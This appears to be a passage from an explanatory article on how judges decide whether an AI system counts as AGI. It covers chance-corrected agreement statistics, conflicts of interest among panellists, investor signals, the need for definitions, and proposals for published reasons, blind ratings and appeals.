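- Another task required AI to explain its play concisely in any computer game that machines play well. The reviewer changed this ruling from no to yes after ChatGPT explained its moves in Scrabble and described how another program might play Montezuma's Revenge.

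The StarCraft reversal is well argued, but the other reversal is doubtful. The reviewer asked ChatGPT to imagine that it had seen the other program play, and a plausible account of an imaginary game doesn't show that a system can explain a real one.

The two changes cancelled out, so the count stayed at ten. They only slightly affected the review's main result, the forecasters' Brier score, which rose from 0.19 to 0.21. This score measures accuracy as an average squared error, so lower is better. If a single ruling on AGI changed, no other ruling would offset the change.

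### Agreement beyond chance

One way to find out how much a ruling depends on the judge is to give several judges the same cases. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, though. Suppose two judges look at 100 systems and each calls 10 of them general. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two judges, corrects for this:

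κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the judges agree on 88 of the 100 systems, κ = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Their agreement is only a third of the way from the level expected by chance (82%) to perfect agreement.

Caban surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of problem, so the share may not hold for the whole field.

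Caban and three language models separately classified the papers in the survey. Their agreement on whether a paper reported a measure of agreement was 0.834 by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that works for any number of judges. They agreed less on whether the measure suited the paper's design, which required more judgement. Depending on the rater, between 61% and 84% of papers had an unsuitable, incomplete or missing measure. Deciding whether a system is generally intelligent is much more like the second question.

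Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 where a score is used to decide whether a company may release a system or has complied with the law. The stricter figure would apply to a ruling on AGI that triggered legal duties. Even so, judges can agree perfectly and all be wrong if the evidence is distorted. A panel that sees only demonstrations edited by the developer would have this problem however carefully it voted.

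### Judges with something to gain

Conflicts of interest distort rulings in a predictable direction. Suppose one of three judges always votes that a system is AGI, and the other two are each independently right 80% of the time. The panel rejects a system that isn't general only if both of them vote no, which happens 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). It therefore wrongly declares such a system AGI 36% of the time, compared with 10.4% for three impartial judges who are each right 80% of the time.

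Panellists' interests do less damage when they are opposed. If OpenAI and Microsoft had each appointed a panellist who always voted its way, the two votes would have cancelled out and the third member would have decided alone. The panel would have been as accurate as one impartial expert but would have cost three times as much. When a company makes the announcement itself, no opposing vote offsets its interest.

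Huxiu observes that the people who set the standard for AGI are also the ones judged by it, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have an account of what they are trying to build. They have valuable inside knowledge, but they also benefit from the publicity of a favourable ruling. Critics can have a stake as well. Marcus's bet with Brundage gives him a financial reason to find that AI has failed, although $20,000 for charity is much less than what Nvidia might gain.

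Investors are sometimes better judges because they lose money when they are wrong. Halperin suggests watching real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, which should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected economic growth. If investors believed that AI would soon add 10 points to growth, the rise would be unmistakable. But Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. This is good evidence that investors didn't expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about generality, because a general system could be too expensive or too tightly regulated to change the economy quickly.

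### Whether judges need a definition first

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that, on the public evidence, Astra hasn't achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her reason supports a slightly different conclusion, that nobody can say whether Astra is AGI. But people often judge clear cases without a definition. They can see that a pocket calculator isn't generally intelligent, and Walsh could name the sort of failure that would count against Astra without listing everything that AGI requires.

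In borderline cases, judges without a common definition may be voting on different questions. For example, if one judge looks for breadth, one for learning ability and one for the ability to do paid work, they will probably vote two to one against a system that can learn almost anything but so far knows very little. The result depends mainly on how many judges use each definition, although it looks like a finding about the system.

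A written definition helps, but applying it still takes judgment. In August 2025 the consultancy Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. In September 2026 it ruled that AGI had arrived with Astra and was "just barely competent". By Forrester's own account, Astra was barely over the threshold for two of the three capabilities, its learning lasted only for one session, and collaboration was the weak point. Another judge could apply the same criteria to Astra and reach the opposite verdict. Forrester's entry level also requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, which many people would call narrow AI.

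Huxiu takes the continuing disagreement as a sign that AGI hasn't arrived, since the argument should stop once a system is really AGI. But people who have different properties in mind will judge that by different criteria, and some would have a financial reason to keep arguing.

Judges need to know at least which property they are looking for, which people to compare the system with, and how much help the system is allowed. They don't need a full list of tasks and probably shouldn't have one, because the main reason for using judges is that they can choose new tasks.

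### Making a ruling easier to check

When experts publish their reasons, other people can find mistakes. The reader who questioned the StarCraft ruling could do so because Rethink Priorities had listed its answer for each task and explained its reasoning in an appendix. If it had published only the total of ten, nobody would have known what to object to. Brockman's and Huang's statements gave critics very little to check. An expert panel on AGI could follow Rethink Priorities' example and publish its view on each requirement, the evidence behind it and any dissenting opinions, with confidential details removed.

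Blind ratings reduce the effect of loyalty and prejudice. In a version of Ng's test, judges could receive spreadsheets, reports and recorded calls from several AI systems and several professionals without knowing the source of each. Some judges will guess the source from the style, so the organisers should ask all judges for their guesses and check whether those who guessed correctly gave different marks. Blinding is harder in a live search for failures because the testers need to know what they are testing.

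A panel can measure its agreement before it rules on anything important. Its members could separately judge 50 older systems and human work samples, including some difficult cases, then calculate alpha to see how closely they agree. A low alpha would show that they understand the definition differently, and they could discuss the cases that divided them and try again with new ones. This wouldn't reveal a misconception they all share, so the organisers also need members from different fields, such as a psychologist, an employer and a robotics engineer, who are less likely to make the same mistakes.

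Appeals can correct errors that remain, as long as someone other than the original judges hears them. Polymarket's system allows disputes and a final vote by token holders, but they need no knowledge of AI, and some may have money on the result. A better arrangement for AGI would send appeals to new judges who have no stake and who see the published reasons and any new evidence. Bets and contracts also need a deadline for appeals, after which payments are final. Researchers need no deadline and can reopen a ruling whenever someone finds that test questions leaked or that the system fails an ordinary task.
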